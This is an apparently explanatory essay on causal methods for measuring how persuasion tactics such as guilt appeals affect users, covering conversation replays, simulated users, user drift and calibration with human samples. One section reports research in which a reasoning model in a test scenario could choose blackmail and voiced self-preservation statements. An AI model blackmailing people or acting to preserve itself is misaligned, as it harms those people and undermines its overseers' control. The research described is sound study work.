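If 12 of 40 continuations end in a donation after the guilt appeal and 10 of 40 do after the plain reply, the appeal's estimated effect for this history is 30% − 25% = 5 percentage points. Averaging these estimates over many histories gives the overall estimate.

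Even identical inputs can lead to different continuations. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents played a game of hidden roles. The experimenters saved 30 games at the start of each day of play and replayed them with one player's speeches reworded. The model could answer the same prompt differently even at the setting meant to make it most predictable, so they also ran replays without rewording. The spread among these replays shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. The experimenters also reused stored answers for everything before the first reworded speech, so the versions could not differ before that point.

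### Who answers in place of the user

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) works out when a replay gives the right answer. Let h be the frozen history, a the next message, and s everything relevant that the history doesn't show. If V(s, h, a) is the expected outcome, then

E[Y | h, a] = average of V(s, h, a) over the hidden states s found among cases with history h.

The proof assumes that the replay restores s. This is possible for a software agent because a computer can save and reload the state of the agent's environment. In a conversation, s includes the user's mood, bank balance and opinion of charities, which nobody can reload. Calling the original user back wouldn't help much, since they would remember the first conversation. Every replay therefore needs a responder, someone or something that answers in the user's place.

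*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) avoided this problem by rerunning the AI assistant, which can be restarted from the same point in a conversation. The researchers rewrote one message by a human participant and had the assistant respond again. The rewrite shifted the assistant's next move in the predicted direction for four assistant models. A test of persuasion has to rerun the human side instead, and there are three ways to do it.

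New participants can read the frozen history, see a randomly assigned reply, and continue the conversation in the original user's place. This measures the average effect of the changed message on real people who read that history, but they may differ from the people who would write it. In a hypothetical case, a reply that appeals to guilt lowers donations by 10 points among people who resent being asked and raises them by 10 points among people who are busy. If 80% of the users who wrote "Not today, sorry" were resentful, the guilt reply lowers donations among them by 6 points. If only 30% of the new readers feel resentful, the replay will show it raising donations by 4 points. Recruiting people who have just refused a similar request would make the readers more like the original users. Randomizing the reply after a refusal in live conversations avoids the problem, because those users wrote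 their own history.

A language model simulating the user can answer each version of the conversation thousands of times. Comparing the replies measures how the changed message affects what that model writes. This matches the effect on people only if the model reacts as they would and doesn't infer a different kind of user in each version.

A model trained to predict outcomes reads the conversation up to and including the changed message and gives, for example, the probability of a donation, without writing a reply. The comparison measures the difference between two predictions. If guilt appears in the training data mostly in conversations with reluctant users, the model may predict a low probability of donation after any message that uses guilt, which brings back the confounding that the replay was meant to remove.

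None of these responders can show what the original person would have done. Even a perfect one would show only that, say, 30% of people in this situation donate after a guilt appeal and 25% after a plain reply. This user may be one of the few who donated because of the guilt appeal, or may be someone who would have donated anyway.

### Choosing which turns to replay

If researchers replay only conversations in which guilt seems to have worked, they need to run new continuations from both the guilt-inducing reply and the plain one. Suppose the chance of a donation is 30% after either reply, and researchers pick conversations that ended in a donation. Comparing the recorded endings with replays of the plain reply would give 100% against 30%, a false effect of 70 percentage points. With new continuations from both replies, the donation rate would be 30% in both branches.

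Replaying only the conversations that ended in a donation still exaggerates the average effect if guilt works better in some histories than in others. Suppose guilt raises the donation rate from 20% to 40% in half of the histories and leaves it at 20% in the rest, for an average effect of 10 points. Two thirds of the donations that follow guilt will come from the histories where it works, so replaying only these donors' conversations would give an effect of about 13 points. Choosing turns where the user's stated belief jumped would cause the same problem.

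The rule should instead rely on what had happened by the time the model replied. Researchers could randomly sample refusals that the model answered with guilt, and remove the guilt. They could also sample refusals that it answered without guilt, and add some. *RATE* treats the effects of these two changes as separate quantities and warns that they can differ substantially. A company considering a ban on guilt needs the first sample, because a ban would change only the replies that use guilt.

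Sampling from all the turns at once gives more weight to long conversations, which may come from the most stubborn users. Drawing one turn from each conversation weights every conversation equally.

### Making the new message fit the conversation

If the new message doesn't sound like the model, responders may react to its oddness. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a similar problem in models that write out their reasoning before acting. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone, they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into its reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect on whether it chose blackmail, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects. The handwritten sentences also left the nearby reasoning unchanged in 24.5% of cases, compared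 with 11.4% for the generated ones. A person reading a chatbot's message differs from a model continuing its own reasoning, but a simulated user might well ignore a clumsy edit in the same way.

The equivalent for a conversation is to have the original model generate many replies to the frozen history and use some that don't use guilt. Labelers still have to check these replies for guilt, because, as *Thought Anchors* (2025) points out, regenerated sentences often repeat the original content when the context allows little else. If 95% of the model's replies at some point use guilt, the other 5% may also be unusual in other ways, such as being very short.

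Rewriting the original reply keeps more of its content, but it requires a paraphrase-only branch that changes the wording and keeps the guilt. This branch is the replay version of the placebo rewrite. *RATE* also compares one rewrite with another, and its proof requires that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they affect the outcome equally whether or not the attribute is present. The first condition could fail here because removing guilt tends to shorten a message, while rewording it need not. The second could fail because polished wording might make a guilt appeal sound insincere without harming a plain reply.

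### When the guilt comes back later

The model writes its own replies after the changed message, so it may well use guilt the next time the user refuses. Macar and colleagues found that ideas they removed from a model's reasoning often resurfaced later in other words, so they counted how many times they had to regenerate the text before an idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. Statements that laid out a plan were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect on what the model did.

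Researchers have to decide whether the model may use guilt again in later replies. If they leave those replies alone, they measure the effect of one guilt appeal by a model that otherwise behaves as usual. If they ban guilt from all later replies in both branches, they measure the effect of a single appeal with none after it. If they ban it only in the branch without the appeal, they compare a model that can keep using guilt with one that can't.

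A ban on guilt should work by regenerating any message that contains it before the responder sees it. Discarding continuations in which guilt reappears would select people by how they responded. Suppose that 30 of 100 responders donate right after the plain reply. The other 70 refuse again, and the model uses guilt with half of them. If 20% of those 70 then donate, whether or not the model uses guilt, the branch's donation rate is 44%. Dropping the 35 continuations with guilt raises the rate to 57% (37 of 65), because everyone dropped had refused twice.

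### How many histories and how many continuations

Let n be the number of histories, m the number of continuations per branch, p the uptake rate, and σ the standard deviation of the true effect across histories. If uptake is about the same in both branches, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√[(σ² + 2p(1 − p)/m) / n].

With 50 conversation histories, 30% uptake and true effects whose standard deviation across histories is 10 percentage points, running one continuation per branch gives the average effect a standard error of √[(0.01 + 0.42)/50], or about 9 points. The 0.01 is the variance of the true effects, and the 0.42 is the variance from random differences between continuations, summed over the two branches. Running 20 continuations per branch reduces the 0.42 to 0.021 and the standard error to about 2.5 points.

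| Histories | Continuations per branch | Total continuations | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.1 |

With 50 histories, the standard error can't fall below 1.4 points, because the histories are only a sample. Spreading the same 2,000 continuations over more histories is slightly more precise, but someone has to write and check a new message for each one. About 200 histories with five continuations per branch is often a sensible compromise. When the responders are people, 2,000 continuations normally require 2,000 participants, since anyone who has already answered will remember the conversation.

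With software responders, researchers can also use the same random numbers in both branches. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* shows that this leaves each branch's expected outcome unchanged. If the two branches then tend to succeed or fail together, the difference between them becomes less noisy.

More continuations can't correct the error from a responder that behaves differently from real users. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports tests in which researchers deliberately made the replays of software-writing agents unreliable. Averaging two replays instead of using one recovered about half a percentage point of the agents' performance, but the paper notes that averaging generally can't remove a systematic shift. If simulated users overstate the effect of guilt by 8 points, the estimate will stay about 8 points too high however many times they answer, even though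 it will look more certain with each run.

### Starting a simulator from a real person's beliefs

One way to test a simulated user is to give it a real participant's starting beliefs and see whether its final beliefs are similar to the participant's. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, did this with a system called PersuasionTrace. American participants rated a proposition from 0 to 100 and then talked with GPT-5, which argued against their initial leaning. They rated the proposition again after each GPT-5 message, so the data show when and how far their beliefs moved.

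For the replay test, Moore and colleagues used 84 conversations about whether social media are making people stupid. A clustering method divided these participants into 44 who moved by about 4 points on average and 40 who moved by about 44. Those in the second group changed their minds mostly early on and then drifted part of the way back. A test that measured belief only at the end would miss that early peak. (Rating a belief again and again may also change how people answer, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge.)

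The participants also rated several related beliefs before and after the conversation. Moore and colleagues gave these starting beliefs to three simulators and ran three new conversations per participant with each, for a total of 252 per simulator. Unlike in the procedure described above, each replay started from the beginning, with no frozen messages and no change of tactic.

One simulator was an ordinary language model that knew the participant's starting belief. A second also had a description of how the related beliefs connected. The third, a Bayesian simulator, stored the beliefs as linked probabilities, updated them with a formula after each message, and used a language model to interpret messages and write replies. As a benchmark, Moore and colleagues compared participants with held-out people, meaning other participants whose starting beliefs fell within the same broad ranges.

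| Stand-in for the participant | Average error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian simulator | 0.1429 |
| Language model with belief structure | 0.1450 |
| Ordinary language model | 0.1454 |
| Held-out people | 0.1507 |

The error combines mistakes about the final belief, the related beliefs and how much the related beliefs changed. All three simulators came slightly closer to the participants than other people did, but Moore and colleagues call this only a pilot signal, because the gaps are small and the set of held-out people is limited. A simulator can also get a low error by varying less than people do. If three people with the same starting beliefs end at 20, 50 and 80, a simulator that always ends at 50 is off by 20 points on average, while the people differ from each other by 40 on average.

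A low error in this test doesn't show that a simulator would react correctly to a changed message, because GPT-5 was the persuader throughout. Moore and colleagues tested such reactions separately on 27 propositions, using a naive persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or false. The ordinary language model moved 7.6 points more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, the one with the belief structure moved 9.8 points more, and the Bayesian simulator moved 6.9 points less. In one case, the ordinary language model's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3 to 92 out of 100 after the repeated sentence, but stayed at 3 after GPT-5's arguments.

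Moore and colleagues didn't try the naive persuader on people, but it seems safe to assume that bare repetition would persuade them less than arguments do. Simulators whose replay errors differed by a quarter of a point gave estimates of an argument's value that differed by more than 14 points. If a replay removed the evidence from a message, persuasion could easily fall with one simulator and rise with another.

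### A paraphrase control in Reddit discussions

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, came closer to the full replay procedure. They took 1,821 Reddit conversations about the DeepSeek, Claude and Llama families of language models. In each one, they hid a user's last message and had a language model infer whether that user was negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) about the AI under discussion. They then rewrote only the last message by someone else and had the model infer the user's stance again.

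| Change to the other person's message | Average shift in inferred stance |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase only | −0.007 |
| Fuller explanation | +0.031 |
| Added arguments | +0.080 |
| Replaced by a meme | +0.088 |

The paraphrase controls for the possibility that any rewriting by a language model makes the inferred stance more positive. On average, the paraphrase didn't have this effect, and the added arguments still raised the stance by 0.087 relative to it. This is a small shift on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper also expresses it as a 44.8% increase, but that is relative to an average starting stance of only 0.179.

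In the paraphrase control, an average change near zero could hide many individual changes that cancel out, for example if rewording made a tenth of the users seem more positive and another tenth more negative. The control also doesn't account for length, since adding arguments presumably made the messages longer. A further version with added sentences that don't favor the AI would help with that. Three annotators did check 540 of the rewrites to see whether they followed the instructions, fitted the conversation and stayed on topic.

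The inferred stance matched the "observed" one in about 78% of conversations. However, a language model also judged the observed stance, with the hidden message included, so this figure doesn't measure agreement with what the users would have reported. The main pattern reappeared in 1,200 more conversations on topics such as nuclear energy and the keto diet. This is good evidence that language models react consistently to these revisions, but Zhang, Shan and colleagues are clear that it isn't evidence of how people would react.

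### Policies scored by their own predictions

*Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) uses predicted outcomes to search for better replies in the charity conversations of Wang and colleagues. The system labels what the potential donor just did, such as reacting negatively to the request, looks up which persuader strategies are linked to that reaction, and retrieves a suitable sentence from elsewhere in the data. A neural network then predicts the donor's next turn as a list of numbers rather than text. The system uses these invented conversations to learn a policy for choosing each reply, and another network predicts how much the donor would give.

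The predicted donations came to $508.78, compared with the $477.62 people actually gave. This 6.5% gain is only a prediction from the network that estimates donations. The system's "causal" links run from the donor's behavior to the persuader's next strategy. They describe how persuaders chose their tactics, which is the source of the confounding in these conversations, and don't show which tactics increase giving.

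In a later paper, *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (2025), Zeng and colleagues added estimates of the donor's personality. This raised the predicted total for the full set of conversations from $1,958 to $3,008 when one model generated the donor's turns, but only from $2,758 to $2,905 with another. The size of the benefit evidently depends a great deal on which model is used.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the predictions are credible because the network's total for the recorded conversations nearly equals the real total. Errors about individual donors can cancel out in a total, so this match is limited support. A network can also be accurate for recorded conversations and badly wrong about invented ones, especially when the system has searched for the replies that score highest. Zeng and colleagues tested neither policy on people.

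### Checking a prediction on people

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a trained predictor this way in their 2025 UK study. They used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. This predictor, a reward model, was the second model mentioned earlier, which chose among at least 12 draft replies at each turn.

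The scores alone could not have shown that this method works. If 12 replies are equally persuasive and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the reply with the highest score will look about 1.6 points better than average, even though choosing it gains nothing. Any policy that picks replies by their predicted donations has the same problem.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore randomly assigned new participants to models with or without the predictor. With open Llama models, the predictor increased persuasion by the 2.32 points mentioned earlier, so what it had learned carried over to real people. With commercial models that had gone through their developers' own training, the change was −0.08 points in one experiment, indistinguishable from zero, and +0.80 in the next. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which left the predictor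 less to choose from.

The trial tested using the predictor at every turn, not its prediction about any single message or tactic. Using it also lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

Checking a predicted effect of guilt would take a narrower trial. Researchers would have the predictor score both versions of the reply in a set of frozen histories, and file those predictions before collecting new data. In live conversations, they would then randomly assign one of the two versions after the same kind of refusal. Suppose the predictor estimates that guilt raises uptake by 6 points after polite refusals and lowers it by 2 after angry ones, but the live results are a 3-point rise and a 1-point drop. The predictions would have the right direction but be twice as large as the measured effects. With uptake near 30%, measuring the 3-point effect to within 3 points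 either way would take about 1,800 polite refusals answered with guilt and 1,800 answered without it.

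## Using simulated users as controls

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. The same persona can talk to a chatbot that uses guilt and to one that doesn't, with no memory of the other conversation. It is still an imperfect control, because two copies of the persona can develop different personalities once the chatbot starts talking, and even a copy that stays the same may not react as a person would.

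### How to build the experiment

Researchers write a prompt that combines a short persona, such as "a 34-year-old nurse in Leeds", with a starting belief, for example that she rates the charity 40 out of 100. They use this prompt to simulate a user in conversations with each version of the chatbot. At the end of each conversation, they ask the simulated user the outcome question, such as how much of a £1 bonus she will donate. With 200 personas, two chatbot versions, and 30 conversations per persona with each version, the experiment has 12,000 conversations.

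Both arms contain the same personas, so chance can't put the more generous ones in one arm, and repeating the conversations averages out the randomness in the model's replies. No person hears the guilt appeals, so researchers can test tactics that would be too cruel to try on, say, people who are grieving. Simulating users is also far cheaper than recruiting people.

The simulated nurse has no bonus to lose, though, so a simulated donation is closer to a stated intention than to an act.

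### How one persona becomes two people

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that an experiment on simulated users is really an observational study. A persona specifies little about the user, and the model infers the rest from whatever text it has, including the chatbot's messages. In their example, two health coaches each talk to "a 30-year-old man". The model may play a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone less active if the coach makes only general remarks. This difference between arms in the simulated user's unstated traits is called user drift.

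Let L be the traits in the persona, X all of the user's traits, and A the arm, with 1 for guilt and 0 for no guilt. Real people have all their traits before anyone assigns them to an arm. Both arms therefore draw from the same population, P(X | L), and the average outcome in arm a is

E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] × P(X = x | L).

A simulator reads the persona, then the chatbot's messages, and only then settles what kind of person would reply. It draws the unstated traits from P(X | A, L), so its average outcome is

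E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] × P(X = x | A = a, L).

The two averages are sure to match only if the arm carries no information about the user. Bayes' rule gives the condition:

P(X = x | A = a, L) = P(X = x | L) × P(A = a | X = x, L) / P(A = a | L).

The term P(A = a | X = x, L) is how often people with trait x receive tactic a in the model's training text. If persuaders in that text use guilt mostly on people who are refusing, the model will tend to simulate a reluctant person whenever the persuader uses guilt. This brings back the confounding, as can also happen with a model trained to predict outcomes.

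Suppose that half of all people are willing to sign a petition, and that in the training text guilt appears in 40% of conversations with willing people and 60% of those with reluctant people. A model that has learned this pattern will play a willing person in 40% of conversations with guilt and 60% of those without. Each type of person signs at the rates given in the first invented example.

| | Without guilt | With guilt |
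|---|---|---|
| Simulated users who are willing | 60% | 40% |
| Willing users who sign | 80% | 85% |
| Reluctant users who sign | 20% | 25% |
| All simulated users who sign | 56% | 49% |

Guilt raises signing by 5 points in both groups, but the experiment shows a drop of 7. The 12-point difference is selection bias caused by the change in who is answering. If the training text had a different pattern, drift could just as easily exaggerate a tactic's benefit.

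### Asking about what the tactic can't change

Negative control outcomes, which the tactic can't affect in real users, can also reveal drift. For example, researchers can ask simulated users where they grew up. If the answers differ between arms by more than chance would explain, the arms contain different simulated people.

Lin and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance. If Z is the answer, then for each persona

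TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|.

The distance is 0 when simulated users in both arms give the same mix of answers and 1 when the arms have no answer in common. If 60% of users in the arm without guilt and 45% in the arm with guilt report that they volunteered for a charity last year, the distance is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15.

Even without drift, chance alone keeps the measured distance above zero. For a yes-or-no question that divides users evenly, the distance then averages about 0.10 with 30 conversations per arm and about 0.25 with five. Researchers can estimate the distance due to chance by running one arm twice and comparing the two runs.

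A good control question is hard to find. A guilt appeal can't change where someone grew up, but that fact reveals little about generosity, so the answers could look the same in both arms even if willingness has drifted. Volunteering is more closely related to willingness, but real people might exaggerate how much they volunteer after a guilt appeal. It helps to ask several questions and to try them first on some real people in both arms.

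Lin and colleagues tested six models in three settings. In one, the simulated user read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then gave an opinion on illegal immigration. In the others, the user asked for a book or a movie, and a chatbot praised or criticized a particular title. The control questions covered race, citizenship, party and ideology, along with some related opinions and whether the user had heard of the title.

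The answers differed substantially between arms for most models. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little in the movie setting, and Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they infer less from context. The survey results don't fit this explanation well, since the small Gemma-3-4B drifted especially far there. Some of the control questions are also doubtful. One was about how much priority to give terrorism, and a statement about national security could easily change a real person's answer.

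### Writing more of the person into the prompt

Researchers can fix this problem by specifying more of each persona, so that the model fills in fewer traits. After running the conversations in both arms, they ask the simulated users about traits the persona doesn't specify. For each persona, they pick one set of answers at random from the two arms combined, add it to the persona, and run both arms again with the longer description. In the petition example, 60% of users in one arm and 40% in the other are willing, so drawing equally from both makes half of the personas willing. With that trait fixed in the prompt, 50% of users sign without the guilt tactic and 55% sign with it, which is the correct 5-point effect.

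In practice, nobody knows which trait to hold fixed. Lin and colleagues added traits two at a time, starting with region, income, education and marital status. In the survey, adding these traits increased drift at first for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3. Adding religion seemed to reduce drift, as did adding questions closely tied to the topic, such as whether the user worked in an industry that often employs immigrants.

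The results were less consistent in the conversations about books and movies. Drift fell clearly for Gemma-4-31B in both settings, but the repair had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed during the first rounds and then leveled off, as we would expect if drift had been distorting them. But a stable estimate can still be wrong if an important trait remains unspecified or if the simulator doesn't react as people do.

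### Customers with an assigned goal

Much of the evidence on whether simulators behave like people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the same customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks. They scored similarity to people from 0 to 100, averaging scores for communication style, how users gave information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, task outcomes and ratings of the service. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

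A simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another. GPT-4o came close to people on task outcomes, with a calibration error of 0.096, compared with 0.081 between groups of people. But it scored 31.5 on communication style, compared with 87.4 for people.

The choice of simulator can also change the result of a test. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) switched the simulator from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 while keeping the same customer-service agent. The agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%, a bigger change than many tactics produce in people. On 18 retail tasks, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with American users by an average of 15.1 percentage points across difficulty levels. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular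 English.

These participants were told what to want. Someone assigned to return a pair of shoes can't decide to keep them, so neither study tests whether a simulated user resists persuasion the way a real user would.

### Changing beliefs

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested persuasion more directly. They had 391 British participants rate their stance on three topics, such as universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments about each. Six LLMs then simulated each participant, given that person's starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality.

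Five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction compared with the participants' final stances. Large errors in opposite directions could still cancel out, and the average error ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 on a five-point scale. Participants often didn't change their stance at all but sometimes changed it a lot, while the models changed theirs more often and by smaller steps.

Without the participants' real starting stances, all six models failed to reproduce those stances from the other information, and their final stances were then wrong too. Leaving out demographics and personality made no consistent difference in the three models for which Pohl and colleagues tried it. Together with the drift results, this suggests that a persona should contain whatever bears on the decision, above all the starting belief, and that a list of demographics is a poor substitute.

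### Pushing back and walking away

If a simulated user never resists, almost any tactic will look effective. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang gave simulators each conversation up to that point and had them generate the user's next message. The table shows how often the replies contained pushback.

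| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Luna reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the very claim it was supposed to believe. Opus pushed back about twice as often as people did, but it did distinguish a challenge from an endorsement. A tactic's effect is a difference between two conditions, so a simulator with the wrong overall level can still be useful, and one with a realistic level can be useless. (The Claude models answered only about 200 conversations, so their differences are imprecise.)

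Luna's result depends partly on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often wrote that the assistant had misread its request. If all these replies count as pushback, Luna responds to challenges about as strongly as real users do. Huang estimates that about half should count, which puts Luna 5 to 8 points below real users. Nobody randomized the challenges, so the 12.3 points for real users may not be a purely causal effect.

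*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with people deciding whether to spend their own money. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to a chosen point and compared its next message with the customer's. Among people who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages seemed to consider a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones.

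Chen concludes that simulators fail to distinguish the customers who should lose interest, but splitting the messages by who eventually paid makes this conclusion hard to judge. Suppose that at some point half of the customers write "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and do buy. Even a perfect simulator has no information about who will buy, so it would write each reply half of the time in both groups. It would therefore look too interested compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers.

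When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or silent, its average error almost disappeared, and the remaining errors followed this pattern. Chen takes them to mean that the instruction only moved the problem from non-buyers to buyers, but a fairly good simulator could also produce them. The original simulator was clearly too interested overall, so permission to disengage seems worth including in any prompt.

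### The size of an effect and the order of tactics

Chen also sorted 595 points in the conversations by what the sales agent had just done. This comparison doesn't depend on who eventually paid. The table shows the share of next messages in which the customer seemed to be considering a purchase.

| Agent's last move | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Pitched the service | 45.3% | 75.2% |
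| Pushed to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Answered an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% |
| Reassured the customer | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| Built rapport | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |

The tactics rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Pitching leads pushing by about 4 points among real customers and by 23 among simulated ones. A company that relied on the simulation would greatly overestimate what it could gain by pitching more. The matching order is also weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems, because both columns follow the same conversation histories, and the agent pitched and asked neutral questions at different stages.

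Other evidence is less encouraging about using simulated users to rank tactics. Pohl and colleagues asked participants and models which of the three comments was most convincing, and the two sets of rankings were practically unrelated (correlations between −0.04 and 0.02). The participants also disagreed a great deal with one another, so there may have been little consensus for a simulator to predict. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) used Reddit discussions in which the original posters confirmed whether a reply had changed their view. Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, compared with those posters. A simulated comparison of guilt and expert evidence would therefore probably be biased against guilt.

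Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) got better results in *PRISM-X* when comparing whole chatbots. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four chatbots and rank them, then repeated the experiment with a simulated twin of each person. The chatbots' overall scores from the twins had a correlation of 0.98 with their scores from the humans, but this is based on only four chatbots. Individual twins chose the same favorite as their human counterparts just 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The twins also ranked the chatbot listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in 7.2%. Randomizing the order stops this bias from favoring one chatbot, but the bias still adds noise.

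The chatbots were more opinionated and more sycophantic with simulated users than with people, even though the models were the same. A manipulation check on simulated conversations therefore can't establish how often a tactic will appear in real ones.

Realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects either. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 interventions. Three small, older models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in the average treatment effects were about 9 points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers, the treatment-effect error grew in eight of nine cases.

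The errors were largest for actions. Belief and action correlated at only 0.11 among real participants, but at 0.39 to 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations, depending on the prompt. Such a simulator could easily fail to reproduce the result of the petition experiments, where facts worked well for changing attitudes but comparatively poorly for getting people to sign.

### Experiments that simulation predicted well

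Simulation has also had successes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons with published experiments. Simulated and real effects had a correlation of about 0.85 across 70 preregistered survey experiments, and about 0.5 across 156 experiments in psychology and management. The first comparison is especially encouraging because it also tested new scenarios, which a model can't have memorized. In both comparisons, the simulated effects were larger than the real ones on average.

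The second comparison shows why a statistically significant simulated effect is weak evidence that a tactic works when the simulator nearly always produces one. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none.

Simulated effects may also correlate highly with true effects across very different experiments but less so across similar tactics. Suppose that true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points across the experiments, and that simulated effects equal the true ones plus random errors. A correlation of 0.85 then implies that the errors have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the true effects of several similar tactics have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, the same errors reduce the correlation to about 0.44. Simulation is therefore better at separating strong interventions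 from useless ones than at choosing between similar tactics such as guilt and urgency.

### A protocol with placebos and real people

Simulation can help researchers find confusing instructions or drop unpromising tactics before a human study. To estimate a tactic's effect on people, they also need human data.

1. Build the personas from real people's traits and starting beliefs, and let the simulated user refuse or leave.
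2. Add two placebo arms, one that repeats the control arm and one that only rewords its messages.
3. Run every arm with several simulator models from different developers.
4. Ask negative control questions, and repair the personas if the arms with and without the tactic differ more than the two control runs do.
5. Randomly assign a calibration sample of real people to the tactic or the control, and simulate each of them in the arm they received.
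6. Correct the simulated results with the human ones, using a method chosen in advance.

The rewording arm matters because simulators can react strongly to trivial changes. Pohl and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's support for a universal basic income fell by 0.54 points when the statement it rated favored the policy, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed it. People's support fell by similar amounts with either wording (0.43 and 0.36). An arm that merely repeats a claim is another useful placebo, since repetition persuaded two of the simulators in PersuasionTrace more than arguments did.

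Running several models shows how much the result depends on the model used to simulate users. If guilt raises donations by 8 points with one model and lowers them by 3 points with another, researchers should report both results instead of averaging them. Agreement between models is reassuring but not conclusive, because models from different developers are trained on much of the same text and may share errors.

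### Correcting simulated results with human ones

The calibration sample does more than show whether the simulator is wrong. Hullman and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses simulated answers to make a human estimate more precise without taking over the simulator's bias. In each arm, the corrected average is

average of the real people − λ × (average of their simulated twins − average of a large set of simulated users),

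where λ sets how much weight the simulation gets. The large set must represent the same population as the real people, and the simulator must not have learned from their answers.

Suppose that each arm has 400 real people and 20,000 further simulated users, and that λ is 0.5.

| Who signs | With guilt | Without guilt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 38% | 34% | 4 |
| Their simulated twins | 52% | 41% | 11 |
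| Large simulated set | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| Corrected estimate | 37% | 34.5% | 2.5 |

In the guilt arm, the twins signed slightly more often than simulated users in general, which suggests that chance put slightly more persuadable people in that arm. The correction therefore lowers the arm's signing rate by 1 point. It raises the other arm's rate by half a point because the twins there signed slightly less often than simulated users in general. The simulator greatly overestimates signing in both arms, but this error affects the twins' average and the general simulated average alike, so it cancels out, as does user drift.

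How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation within an arm between what people do and what their twins do. Let n be the number of real people in the arm, N the number of further simulated users, and σ_Y and σ_S the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes. The variance of the corrected average is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / n + λ²σ_S² / N.

With unlimited simulations, the last term disappears. The remainder is smallest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_S, and substituting this value gives

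(σ_Y² − 2ρ²σ_Y² + ρ²σ_Y²) / n = (1 − ρ²) σ_Y² / n.

The variance therefore falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. Because variance is inversely proportional to the sample size n, a study needs only 1 − ρ² times as many people to reach its original precision.

| Correlation ρ | Human sample saved | People needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 990 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
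| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

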